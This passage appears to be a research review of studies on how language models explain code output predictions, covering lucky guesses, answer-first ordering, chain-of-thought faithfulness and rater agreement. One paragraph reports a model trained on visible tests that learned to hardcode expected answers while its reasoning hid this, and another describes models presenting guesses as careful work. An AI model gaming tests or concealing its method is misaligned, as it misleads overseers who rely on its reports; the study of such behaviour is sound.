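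The rules also have to deal with omissions, because no explanation mentions every step. One workable test is whether the output depends on the missing step and the reader would have to run part of the program to supply it. Suppose a reply to the GPT-5.2 problem mentioned only one pair, (-5) × (-4) = 20, and called 20 the largest product. Nothing in it would be false, but a reader would have to work out the other two pairs to know that 20 was the largest. A third label, "incomplete", would suit such a reply better than "sound" or "flawed", and would help graders measure how much of a small model's share of lucky guesses comes from brief explanations.

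Models sometimes contradict themselves. If a model withdraws a statement, as Qwen2.5-Coder does when it begins its retry by admitting a misunderstanding, raters should judge the corrected version. If it makes a true and a false statement and withdraws neither, as in "runs once because 1 < 1 is false", the reply counts as flawed under the strict rule, because the reader can't tell which statement the model would rely on for the next input.

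Applying these rules to the printed examples changes two of the five sound labels, Llama's and GraniteCode's. That gives no error rate for the roughly 2,385 labels in the study, because Orvalho and Kwiatkowska chose the examples, probably to illustrate each class rather than to sample it. Even if they had drawn the four retries at random, two errors in four would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, by the usual 95% interval. The examples do show that such errors remained despite three labels per reply, a step for settling disagreements and, presumably, another look when Orvalho and Kwiatkowska picked the replies for print.

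### What a correct second attempt is worth

The retries are also weaker evidence of understanding because each rejection rules out an answer. Once GraniteCode had been told that True was wrong for `isAcronym`, only False was left.

The same effect is present but weaker when there are more possible outputs. A guesser who faces *k* equally likely outputs and never repeats a rejected answer misses the first try with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*. After that miss, one option is gone, so the chance of missing again is (*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1). Multiplying *m* such fractions gives (*k* − *m*)/*k*, the chance of missing *m* times in a row. The guesser therefore succeeds within *m* tries with probability *m*/*k*, for *m* up to *k*. After a first miss, the chance of success within *r* further tries is *r*/(*k* − 1), up to a maximum of 1.

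| Possible outputs | Right on the first try | Right on the second try, after a miss | Right within four retries, after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 44% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 4% |

These chances determine how much a correct answer should count. Suppose a model that follows the program always gets the output right. For a function with *k* possible outputs, a correct first answer then multiplies the odds that the model followed the program rather than guessed by *k*, and a correct second answer multiplies them by *k* − 1. For a true-or-false function, the factor is 2 on the first attempt and 1 on the second, so a correct second answer carries no information. With ten possible outputs, the factor is 10 on the first attempt and 9 on the second. If we know only that the model succeeded on one of four retries,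 the factor is 9/4, or 2.25. The published table gives only this much detail, because it puts all later attempts in one class.

Some real models repeat a rejected answer, which makes them less likely than this guesser to be right. Others can improve their chances by narrowing the options without following the code. In Llama's example, the cars cover points between 1 and 8, so the count cannot exceed 8, and once 8 is ruled out, 7 is the obvious next guess.

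Sound reasoning after a retry accounted for 18.9% of Llama's correct predictions (35 programs) and 13.8% of GraniteCode's (23 programs). Elimination alone cannot put a reply in this class, because the raters also had to accept the explanation, but it could easily produce that many correct answers. Llama was wrong at first on between 329 and 431 programs, depending on how many of its lucky answers came on the first try. If about one in ten of those programs returned True or False, switching the answer would produce 35 correct predictions. For GraniteCode to reach 23, 6% to 7% of the programs it first got wrong would have to return True or False.

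The case that feedback improved these models' reasoning depends almost entirely on the labels for their second explanations. The study prints one example from each of the two models, and neither example's label fits the definition. This weakens the argument that the raters' approval rules out the possibility that the models merely switched answers, although most of the other 56 explanations may be fine. Testers could avoid the problem by changing the input after a mistake. If GraniteCode's second question had been about "aa" instead of "a", its claim that the first letters are "an" would have led to a wrong answer.

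The study reports sound first attempts separately, so readers can leave the retries out. Without them, CodeGemma has 82 correct and sound predictions, Mistral 78, GraniteCode 72 and Llama 48, so GraniteCode loses its lead among the four least accurate models.

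## When the explanation comes after the answer

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska ask each model to complete the assertion and then explain its reasoning. In the printed examples, Llama 3.2, GraniteCode, CodeGemma, Mistral and GPT-5.2 give the output before the explanation, while Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder go through the program first and then state the output. The raters applied the same definition of soundness to both kinds of reply, but the reasoning can have helped to produce the answer only when it comes first.

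A language model writes its reply one token at a time. It takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token and adds it, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, and its factors depend on the order (the vertical bar means "given"):

- answer first: P(answer | program) × P(explanation | program, answer)
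- reasoning first: P(reasoning | program) × P(answer | program, reasoning)

In the answer-first product, the probability of the answer does not depend on the explanation, which does not exist yet. When Mistral wrote False for `isAcronym`, the text before it consisted of the prompt and a copy of the program, so whatever led to False happened inside the network. The explanation depends on the answer, which Mistral could no longer change by the time it wrote the explanation. In a retry, the earlier explanation is already part of the text and can influence the second answer.

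A model that answers without reasoning first isn't necessarily guessing. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, correctly predicted 37.8% of CRUXEval outputs this way, and 49.3% after extra training on the task. Gu and colleagues show problems that GPT-4 answered directly and correctly but two other models got wrong. The answers include lists of numbers and rearranged strings that a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

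Whether a model explains before or after answering can also change which reasons it gives. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), models resolving moral dilemmas appealed more to duties when they reasoned before deciding, and more to consequences when they explained a decision they had already made. Code may be different because a program, unlike a moral dilemma, has only one correct account of how it produces its output.

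Testers have a practical reason to ask for the answer first. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, compared the two orders on questions about images and found fewer formatting errors when the answer came first. That helps when software has to extract the answer, as it does in the Oxford study.

### Order and the share of lucky answers

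The four models with the highest shares of lucky correct answers all answered first in the printed examples.

| Model | Order in the printed replies | Lucky (% of correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Answer first | 55.1 |
| Mistral | Answer first | 50.0 |
| CodeGemma | Answer first | 44.7 |
| GraniteCode | Answer first | 43.1 |
| SemCoder | Reasoning first | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Reasoning first | 10.3 |
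| GPT-5.2 | Answer first | 0.2 |

This is weak evidence, because the study prints only one program per model, the order may vary over the other 478, and GPT-5.2 shows that a strong model can answer first and still explain well. But there is reason to expect the pattern even among equally skilled models, since the raters read only correct predictions. When a model reasons first, a false step often leads to a wrong output, so raters never see the reply. A false step in an explanation that follows the answer can't affect the output, so the reply stays in the sample and counts as lucky.

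Suppose two models each write a flawed explanation for 40% of programs. One answers first, and its flawed explanations are spread evenly over right and wrong answers, so 40% of its correct answers are lucky. The other reasons first. Its sound reasoning always gives the right output, and its flawed reasoning does so one time in ten. It gets 60% + 4% = 64% of the outputs right, and only 4 in every 64 correct answers, about 6%, are lucky. The even spread is an extreme assumption, since a program that is hard to predict is usually hard to explain too. Still, some of the measured difference between Mistral and SemCoder may come from their reply formats.

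Testers could remove this difference by fixing the order. Gu and colleagues did so in their prompt for written reasoning, where they told the model to reason step by step before answering.

### Reasoning that the user does not see

The order of the visible text can mislead as well. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a format in which many recent models write a block of reasoning between special markers before their final reply. Some providers hide that block or show only a summary, so a visible reply that opens with the answer may follow pages of reasoning.

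When a model reasons in a hidden block before answering, its visible explanation is a second account that can differ from the first. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) uses a judge model to compare the two texts. The judge's instructions include the example of a model that guesses in its hidden reasoning and then presents the answer as the result of careful work. A model can also work through the program correctly in its hidden reasoning and then summarise that reasoning badly.

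Orvalho and Kwiatkowska do not report whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 reasoned in hidden text. GPT-5.2's first answer to the largest-product problem contradicted the explanation below it, which suggests it did little reasoning before answering, but one reply can't show whether hidden reasoning was on for the other 478 programs. If it was on, the near-perfect labels for these two models apply only to their summaries, because nobody read the reasoning that led to the answers.

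### Sound and faithful are different properties

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The concern that it often isn't goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models gave plausible explanations without mentioning cues in the prompt that had swayed their answers. Soundness instead depends on whether the reasoning matches the program. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful reasoning, has its judges accept a flawed explanation as faithful if it truthfully represents the model's flawed reasoning.

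A rater who treats soundness as evidence of how the model got its answer can therefore make two opposite mistakes:

| How the model reached the correct answer | Sound explanation | Flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It followed the program | Label gives the right impression | Label makes the answer look like luck |
| It guessed or remembered | Label makes the answer look earned | Label gives the right impression |

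The first mistake is easy to make with a short, well-known function such as `isAcronym`, because a model can describe the function correctly even if it recalled the output. The opposite mistake is possible with GraniteCode's retry, because the model may have compared "aa" with "a" internally and then miscopied the letters as "an" in its explanation.

The two mistakes do not cancel predictably. Let *f* be the share of a model's correct answers for which it followed the program, *a* the chance of a flawed explanation in those cases, and *b* the chance in the others. The lucky share is then *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*. Mistral's 50% is equally consistent with a model that always followed the program but described it badly half the time (*f* = 1, *a* = 0.5) and one that never followed the program but described it well half the time (*f* = 0, *b* = 0.5).

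### Inserting false reasoning

Researchers can study *f* by altering the model's written steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the principle that if a model depends on those steps, changing one that matters should change the answer in a predictable way.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) applied this idea to twelve open models and 7,186 problems in seven fields. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible reasoning with a subtle flaw that led to a wrong answer. The researchers placed this at the start of the model's reasoning block, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They used a problem only if the inserted reasoning contradicted the model's original view. A model passed if the insertion changed its reasoning or its answer, and if its reasoning and answer agreed both with and without the insertion. The model could change direction if it pointed out the flaw.

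The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Pass rates ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. By field, the pass rate was lowest for writing code, at 24.2%, compared with 70.2% for legal questions. In most failures, the reasoning and the answer did not match after the insertion. In one such pattern, which Han and colleagues call a "silent correction", the model accepts the false step in its reasoning but gives the right answer without explaining the change. A rater in the Oxford study would call such a reply a correct guess based on flawed reasoning, although the model had evidently found the right answer in some other way.

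The code problems, some of them from LiveCodeBench, ask the model to write a program, not predict its output. The pass rule is also strict. Taken literally, it fails a model that openly rejects the inserted flaw and returns to its original answer, because neither the conclusion of its reasoning nor its answer has changed. The 49.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models' ordinary reasoning is unfaithful.

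In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) split the question into three properties. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the prompt adds no information about the answer beyond what the reasoning provides, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. They measure sufficiency by how much uncertainty about the answer remains when a second model reads only the reasoning. For a true-or-false answer, the remaining uncertainty is one bit if the reasoning leaves both values equally likely and zero if it determines the answer.

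An expert rater is in much the same position as the second model. A sound explanation of a program's run should be sufficient, since anyone can read the output from it, and it will usually be complete for the same reason. But Jia and colleagues point out that nobody can establish necessity from transcripts alone. If a model remembers an output and then describes the program correctly, its explanation would be sufficient and complete but not necessary.

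To test their measures, Jia and colleagues added hints to hard science questions and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The measures based on uncertainty and on the network's sensitivity to each token ranked the two models the same way, but one measure of necessity ranked them in the opposite order. With only two models, a measure that ranked at random would get the order right half the time.

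Their experiment on code repair shows that an explanation can omit the method a model actually used. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to fix faulty programs and rewarded it for passing visible tests. The model learned to write programs that listed the expected answers instead of computing them. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and its reasoning almost never mentioned the list. In one printed example, the reasoning discusses empty lists and other special cases, but the program below it contains the answers to all eight visible tests. When they changed the training so that only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the model's updates, the model still listed the answers, but its reasoning showed that it was doing so.

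### A test on output prediction

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an editing test on output prediction, with 788 CRUXEval functions and twelve models. Each model had to list the variables' values line by line and then give the output. In the paper's example, a function adds 1 to `x`, stores the result in `y` and returns `y * 2`. For an input of 3, the model correctly writes y = 4 and answers 8. The researchers then change the written step to y = 7 and ask for the output again. A model that relies on its steps should answer 14. When a model's original steps were wrong, the researchers replaced them with the correct ones.

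The table gives the results for six of the models. The last column is the share of initially consistent answers that also followed the edit, calculated by dividing the third column by the second.

| Model | Answer fits the model's own steps (%) | Also fits the edited steps (%) | Followed the edit, if consistent at first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 43 | 72 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 46 | 29 | 63 |
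| Qwen3 8B | 55 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66 | 24 | 36 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48 | 16 | 33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 74 | 16 | 22 |

All these models wrote their steps before the answer, so putting the reasoning first does not guarantee that the answer depends on it. The largest Qwen model had the most consistent replies before the edit and was the least likely to follow the edit. Somov and colleagues think capable models calculate the output directly from the function, which is still in the prompt.

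Another explanation is that the models detected the contradiction. In the program, `y` equals 4, so 8 is still the correct output, and a programmer might prefer a model that does not rely on a false 7. Somov and colleagues tried to rule this out by instructing two models to treat the written steps as the ultimate truth. Qwen3 8B's score stayed at 30% and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 22% to 25%, so the instruction made little difference.

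The researchers also let models pass the steps to a tool that worked out the output, and most of the gap disappeared. They read this as proof that the models had been bypassing their steps, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute the gap largely to the difficulty of working out an answer from the steps. The tool removes both problems because the model only has to copy text, so this experiment can't separate their effects. The editing test shows that a model could reach the output without the written value, but not whether it used that value before the edit.

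Written steps have more influence on the answer in other tasks. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of invented facts to look up. Editing a step in the text changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. When they replaced the network's internal values at that step, the figure was 76.9%, so text editing may exaggerate the influence of the written words. In Somov and colleagues' test on CRUXEval, the same model followed only 22% of all edits. One difference is that the model could write its remaining steps after the edit in the lookup task, whereas Somov and colleagues required the output immediately.

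Difficulty probably matters too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B and made the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. A model that can solve a problem without written steps depends on them little, so a small model facing a long loop should depend on them more than a large one does. Four of the small models in the Oxford study answered first, at least in the printed examples, and so did not have written steps to help them reach an answer.

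### What the labels can support

Sceptics hold that reading the text cannot reveal a guess. The editing tests support them, and their argument is strongest for replies that give the answer first. Two models could give the same answer and the same explanation even if one had followed the program and the other had guessed, and a rater would have to give both the same label.

Reading an explanation can still rule out some ways the model might have reached its answer. CodeGemma's explanation of `isAcronym` leads to True, so it cannot be how the model arrived at False, though how it did so remains unknown. Models may also settle on an answer before they reason less often than sceptics suggest. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) looked for this in open models working on mathematics problems and found it in under 5% of cases. Garcia also found that, in tests that corrupt written reasoning,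 the influence of a stated final answer can be mistaken for the influence of the steps. When the closing answer line was removed, the damage from corrupting the last third of a solution fell from 76 percentage points to 4.

Defenders of the labels reply that a label measures whether the account is accurate, and that readers need to know this. A false account of `sum_even` misleads a programmer however the model arrived at 6. There is some evidence that accurate steps are useful beyond the original question. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) took written solutions to school mathematics problems and applied their steps to altered versions of the questions. Steps from correct solutions gave the correct new answer 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for steps from wrong solutions. Steps from correct solutions are therefore a good guide to the problem, whether or not the model used them.

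If the labels measure accuracy, they support the claim that Llama 3.2 misdescribed the program when explaining 55.1% of its correct predictions, though individual labels are open to doubt. They can also help programmers decide which models' explanations to trust. They do not show that Llama 3.2 guessed those answers, even though the class is called "correct guesses". Turpin and colleagues studied explanations that hid the cause of an answer, whereas the Oxford raters looked for explanations that misdescribed a program. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska nevertheless write that their study extends Turpin and colleagues' work to programs and finds similar phenomena.

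To support a claim about guessing, researchers would need replies that give the reasoning before the answer, a record of any hidden reasoning, and a test that edits the reasoning for the same programs. Outsiders could do all of this with the seven open models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are harder to test because many closed systems check for altered reasoning, and Han and colleagues found that models often treated reasoning supplied in a separate message as the user's own words.

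## Two studies of code reasoning that chose different answers to read

The Oxford raters read only explanations of correct predictions. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Mohammad Abdollahi and five colleagues at two Canadian universities also had models predict outputs, but they read only the explanations that ended in a wrong prediction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, had models write code instead, and they report labels for both right and wrong answers. The choice of which answers to read limits what the raters' labels can show, however careful the raters are.

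### Reading only the failures

Abdollahi and colleagues collected 427 Python programs: all 164 from HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, and 263 solutions to medium or hard problems from LiveCodeBench. They prepared twelve inputs for each program. Five were ordinary test cases, five were edge cases such as empty strings or the largest permitted numbers, and two were invalid, such as a call with a missing argument, which the model had to recognise as invalid. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet each made 5,124 predictions, 20,496 in total. Their success rates ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the set of programs and the type of input.

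The published failure counts add up to 1,716, of which 1,424 were on valid inputs. The other 18,780 answers were right, and the researchers did not read the explanations for them. They reasoned that a model derives its output from its written reasoning, so a wrong output probably reflects a flaw in that reasoning. The editing tests on CRUXEval cast doubt on this premise, since many models kept their answer when a written step changed. Even if the premise holds, a right output could still come from flawed reasoning.

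*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) also examines failures. The researchers sorted them into groups and read 400, half from output prediction. Failures are convenient to read because the rater knows something went wrong and can work back from the wrong output.

Three of the Canadian authors labelled the failures independently. They recorded the first statement at which the model's account departed from the real run, and then why the reasoning as a whole went wrong. The other three authors reviewed these labels, and the group settled disagreements by consensus. All six then used card sorting, grouping similar cases without fixing the categories in advance, and arrived at nine types of error. The counts below add up the published figures for the four models.

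| Error type | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 | 670 |
| Indexing | Reads `range(-11, 0, -1)` as −11 to −1, when it gives no numbers | 127 |
| Misreporting the final output | Reaches "aaayyyaba" but reports "aaayyyaab" | 116 |
| Skipping statements | Leaves out updates to a value inside a loop | 113 |
| Lack of fact verification | Fails to check whether 2639 is prime (it is 7 × 13 × 29) | 99 |
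| Misreading the input | Mistakes the length of the input | 97 |
| Control flow | Judges two different characters equal in a condition | 89 |
| Misjudging a built-in function | Gives the wrong result for a standard hash function | 55 |
| Hallucination | Claims that a slow program exceeds a time limit | 34 |

The total of 1,400 is 24 short of the number of failures on valid inputs, and it excludes the invalid inputs. Computation errors make up 48%. Abdollahi and colleagues name control flow errors as the next most common type, but these rank seventh in their own counts.

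They report no kappa or other measure of agreement. Their description of the labelling also varies, since the section on threats to validity mentions two authors who reviewed the annotations, not three. They don't explain whether each labeller read every failure or only a share. Agreement matters because the types overlap. The `range` example is an indexing error in their scheme, but the model's reasoning had a loop running eleven times when it never ran, which is a control flow error under the Oxford definition.

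One experiment gives some support to the labels. The researchers took 439 computation errors, calculated the faulty step correctly in Python, and gave the model the result along with the correct part of its reasoning. The model then produced the right output in 258 cases, which suggests the raters had often found a step that mattered. However, the researchers did not compare this with letting the model try again without help, and the model would presumably have got some of the 258 right anyway.

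### Sound reasoning with a wrong answer

In the "misreporting" type, the model follows the program properly but states the wrong output, which is the reverse of a lucky correct answer. In the example above, Gemini worked out the string correctly but swapped two letters when it joined the characters.

These 116 failures are 8% of those classified, and they count against the hypothesis that led the researchers to read only failures. They were most common on the HumanEval+ edge cases, at 49 of 348 failures, compared with 17 of 573 on the LiveCodeBench edge cases. Long, repetitive outputs may be part of the reason. One printed edge case repeats the same group of brackets twenty times, so the correct output is a list of twenty identical numbers, which is easy to miscopy.

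Whether such reasoning counts as sound depends on where the slip occurs. If the explanation ends with the right string and the model copies it wrongly into its answer, the explanation is sound. If the slip is in the explanation's last step, the explanation has a data flow error just before the output. The published category includes both cases.

### What the unread predictions could contain

The four models made 15,656 correct predictions on valid inputs. If 0.2% of these were lucky, as for the two strongest models in the Oxford study, about 31 would have flawed explanations. At Qwen2.5-Coder's rate of 10.3%, about 1,600 would. The higher estimate exceeds the 1,284 flawed explanations among the classified failures, so the researchers may have read less than half of the flawed reasoning their models produced.

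Reading only failures can also distort the mix of error types. A wrong sum usually changes the output, but a misread condition may not, as when a model claims that `sum_even` adds every second item. If models made 100 errors of each kind, and 95 of the wrong sums but only 50 of the misread conditions changed the output, raters would conclude that wrong sums were almost twice as common. So the 48% figure for computation errors applies to wrong answers and may not hold for the models' reasoning in general.

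The same problem affects a surprising result about program complexity. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, so it rises with each branch or loop. It averaged 2.78 for programs the models got wrong and 4.10 for those they got right. Abdollahi and colleagues infer that models can struggle unexpectedly with simple code. Another possibility is that models often misdescribe branches but still predict the right output. Testing this would require reading correct predictions.

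A random sample of 300 correct predictions would have been enough for a rough estimate of the share of lucky guesses. If raters had read them and found no flaws, that share would probably be below 1%. Software can also help find lucky guesses. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* proposes checking whether a model's simulated run is coherent, partly to rule out "suspiciously correct output predictions".

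### Labels for right and wrong code

Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 341 programming tasks. Of these, 230 were Python functions from open-source projects, collected in the CoderEval benchmark. The other 111 were feature requests from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Each model wrote reasoning and then code, and the researchers ran the benchmark's tests on the code. This produced 1,023 samples, which they divide as follows.

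| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code passed the tests | 185 | 25 | 210 |
| Code failed the tests | 56 | 757 | 813 |
| Total | 241 | 782 | 1,023 |

Of all the samples with passing code, 25 had flawed reasoning, or 11.9%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Eighteen of the 25 came from Gemini, seven from o1 and none from DeepSeek-R1. Those 18 are 29% of Gemini's 62 passing samples.

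The abstract also gives 18.5% as the share of sound reasoning followed by faulty code, but the published counts give 56 out of 241, or 23.2%. Similarly, the paper gives 3.1% as the share of flawed reasoning followed by passing code, but the counts give 3.2%. Relabeling 14 of the failing samples from sound to flawed would produce both published percentages, since 42/227 is 18.5% and 25/796 is 3.1%. The researchers probably changed 14 labels and forgot to update the percentages.

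Each figure combines very different results from two benchmarks. On CoderEval, 12 of 182 sound explanations (7%) led to failing code, compared with 44 of 59 (75%) on SWE-bench. A new feature in SWE-bench can require coordinated changes to several files, so a model with a good plan still has many chances to make a mistake.

The reliability figures cover only the failures. Four experts, each with more than ten years of programming experience, formed two groups and labelled 262 failures, with a kappa of 0.82. Four students, one of them an undergraduate, then labelled the other 551. Two students read each sample, and their average kappas were above 0.7. Zhang and colleagues do not state who read the 210 passing samples, how many people read each one or how often they agreed. The 11.9% therefore has no reliability figure, and changing ten labels in the same direction would move it to 7% or 17%.

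The labels for DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval raise a further doubt. All 70 explanations with passing code are labelled sound and all 160 with failing code are labelled flawed, so the labels add nothing to the test results. DeepSeek-R1 may really have been that consistent, but on the same 230 tasks the labels differed from the test results 26 times for Gemini and 11 times for o1. The raters could see the error messages when they judged the failures, and may have relied on them too heavily.

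*Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since reused the DeepSeek-R1 labels to compare automatic methods for judging reasoning, because the original data were only partly public. On CoderEval, each method's scores against the reasoning labels match its scores against the test results to four decimal places. That part of the comparison can therefore only show which methods are good at telling whether code passes its tests.

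### What counts as a flaw when a model writes code

An explanation of `sum_even` describes an existing program, but when a model writes code, its explanation is a plan that raters have to compare with the request. Zhang and colleagues count a plan as flawed if it contradicts the request, omits an edge case or puts steps in an unreasonable order. They also count redundant steps as flaws, although these don't necessarily make a plan wrong.

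They also include plans that went wrong because the request was unclear or lacked context. These "external factors" account for 53.6% of the problems found, compared with 40.1% for the model's own reasoning. In one example, the request was to remove the separator from the end of each file path in a list, but it didn't specify what to do with two separators in a row. The model removed both, while the tests required it to remove only one. In another, the function had to check for a software module that wasn't named in the request, so the model used a placeholder.

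A careful programmer could have written either plan. Only the tests show that the assumption about separators was wrong, and if the tests had required the opposite, the same plan would presumably have been labelled sound. For problems like these, the label largely repeats the test result, which increases the number of failures labelled flawed and may make sound reasoning look like a better predictor of working code than it is.

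The right answers are also less certain. An interpreter gives the true output for a program and input, whereas a set of tests checks code on only some inputs. A model might miss an edge case in both its plan and its code, and the code would still pass if the tests omitted that case. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 25 lucky samples exist because models correct flawed steps as they write the code, but gaps in the tests could also produce some of them. For these reasons, the 11.9% isn't comparable with the Oxford rates.

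### Where each study looked

The next table places the labelled answers from all three studies in the same four cells. It counts "misreporting" as sound reasoning.

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Oxford study: about 1,985; Zhang and colleagues: 185 | Oxford study: about 400; Zhang and colleagues: 25 |
| Wrong answer | Abdollahi and colleagues: 116; Zhang and colleagues: 56 | Abdollahi and colleagues: 1,284; Zhang and colleagues: 757 |

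Only Zhang and colleagues have numbers for all four combinations of sound or flawed reasoning with a right or wrong answer. We need all four to calculate how much more often sound reasoning leads to a right answer than flawed reasoning does.

Reading only failures misses a larger share of the flawed reasoning as models become more accurate. Let *a* be the models' accuracy, *l* the lucky share of their correct answers, and *w* the share of their wrong answers with flawed reasoning. The proportion of flawed explanations missed is then *al*/(*al* + (1 − *a*)*w*). In the code-writing study, only 21% of the code passed, so reading only the failures would have missed 25 of the 782 flawed explanations, or 3%. The output predictions on valid inputs were 92% correct, so with the same 11.9% lucky share, reading only the failures would have missed 59% of the flawed explanations.

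Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had people read explanations of both right and wrong answers without sorting them first. Six models each wrote code for 100 tasks, and 227 of the 600 programs passed their tests. Twenty-one graduate students rated the reasoning, with the models' names replaced by "model1", "model2" and so on. According to the paper, each student rated ten tasks and each task had three raters. That would require 30 students, so some students must have rated more than ten tasks or some tasks must have had fewer than three raters.

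The students judged whether each step was necessary, whether it followed from the one before, and whether the reasoning covered every requirement. They found gaps in coverage in 44.5% of cases and logical problems in 7.5%. False steps can still get a high logic score if they fit together. For example, "The loop adds every second item, so it adds 2 and 4, so the total is 6" would get full marks for logic even if the loop did not add every second item.

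Xue and colleagues rated both passing and failing code, so they could have filled in all four cells, but they published only correlations. Less complete reasoning was weakly associated with more failures, with a correlation between completeness and failure of −0.22 on hard tasks and −0.10 on the others.

Li and colleagues also collected new labels without selecting by answer. In one set, GPT-4o judged whether each of 252 short programs contained a bug. Three experts labelled its reasoning, with a kappa of 0.95, and found 153 explanations sound. The paper doesn't give the number of correct verdicts, but its other scores allow an estimate. A method that ranks answers at random has an average precision close to the share of answers that are right, and the methods nearest to random scored about 0.84. That suggests roughly 210 correct verdicts for 153 sound explanations, so at least a quarter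 of the correct verdicts were lucky. The rate is high for such a capable model, but there were only two possible verdicts and half of the programs had a bug, so a guess would be right about half the time.

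## A physics study that measured how far expert raters agree

The code studies don't show how far experts agree when they judge the reasoning behind a right answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska collected three labels for each reply but published no agreement figure, and Zhang and colleagues measured agreement only on code that failed its tests. Two other studies published agreement figures, but their raters did not have to decide whether a step was true. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), raters sorted 92 segments of reasoning about code by their function, such as announcing that the answer is ready, and agreed unanimously on 70. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), Lee, Agarwal and colleagues labelled what each step of a maths or science solution does and which earlier steps it builds on. Their agreement was about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

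Yeadon and colleagues measured how far expert raters agree, using 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Each solution got one label for whether its final answer is right and another for which numbered step, if any, is the first false one. Raters of physics may well disagree more than raters of short programs, because they can't use an interpreter to check the true value at each step. But the judgement is of the same kind, so the figures give some idea of how much raters might disagree about the Oxford labels.

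### Choosing the questions

Yeadon and colleagues began with 228 questions in physics and neighbouring fields. They kept the 99 that had no image, required an exact answer and took several steps of physical reasoning. They used nine of these in a pilot study. They dropped 11 of the other 90 during labelling, mostly because the question made no physical sense or had more than one defensible answer. One of the dropped questions, about metal fatigue, could only be solved by assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer is based on ten million, but one million is just as standard, so a model could reason perfectly and get no credit.

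Of the 99 official answers, 16 were wrong or physically defective, and the researchers corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions in the main study. Without these corrections, some sound solutions would have counted as wrong, and some flawed solutions that matched a faulty answer would have counted as lucky guesses. Output prediction avoids this problem because running the program gives the right answer.

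GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps. The researchers planted no errors, so every false step is a model's own mistake.

### What six raters agreed on

For the pilot, the lead author labelled nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six raters then independently labelled 18 other solutions, three for each of six questions.

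| What the raters had to judge | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 0.859 |
| Which step is the first false one, within one step | 0.643 |
| Which step is the first false one, exactly | 0.434 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave the same label. Six raters form 15 pairs. If they split five to one on a solution, 10 of the 15 pairs agree (0.67), and if they split evenly, 6 agree (0.40).

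The Oxford raters had to decide whether an explanation was sound, so 0.859 is the figure closest to their task, but it may overstate how well they would agree. The pilot did not filter out solutions with wrong answers, and raters can tell from a wrong answer that something went wrong, but the Oxford raters read only correct predictions. The pilot's sample is also small. If its raters had split evenly on all three solutions to one question, that alone would have lowered the average by 0.1.

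Raters agreed much less on the exact step where an error begins, partly because two neighbouring steps are often both defensible choices. A rater may mark either the step that chooses a wrong formula or the next step, which makes that choice explicit.

The raters also judged whether each solution was coherent and what type of error it contained, but Yeadon and colleagues later dropped both questions. Of the 103 coherence judgements, 92.2% were the same. Two raters who gave that common answer equally often, without reading the solutions, would still agree about 85% of the time. Of the 98 error-type judgements, 74.5% fell into just two categories. The solutions may have contained mostly those two types of error, or the raters may have fallen back on the two broadest labels. The same doubt applies to Abdollahi and colleagues' nine types of prediction error.

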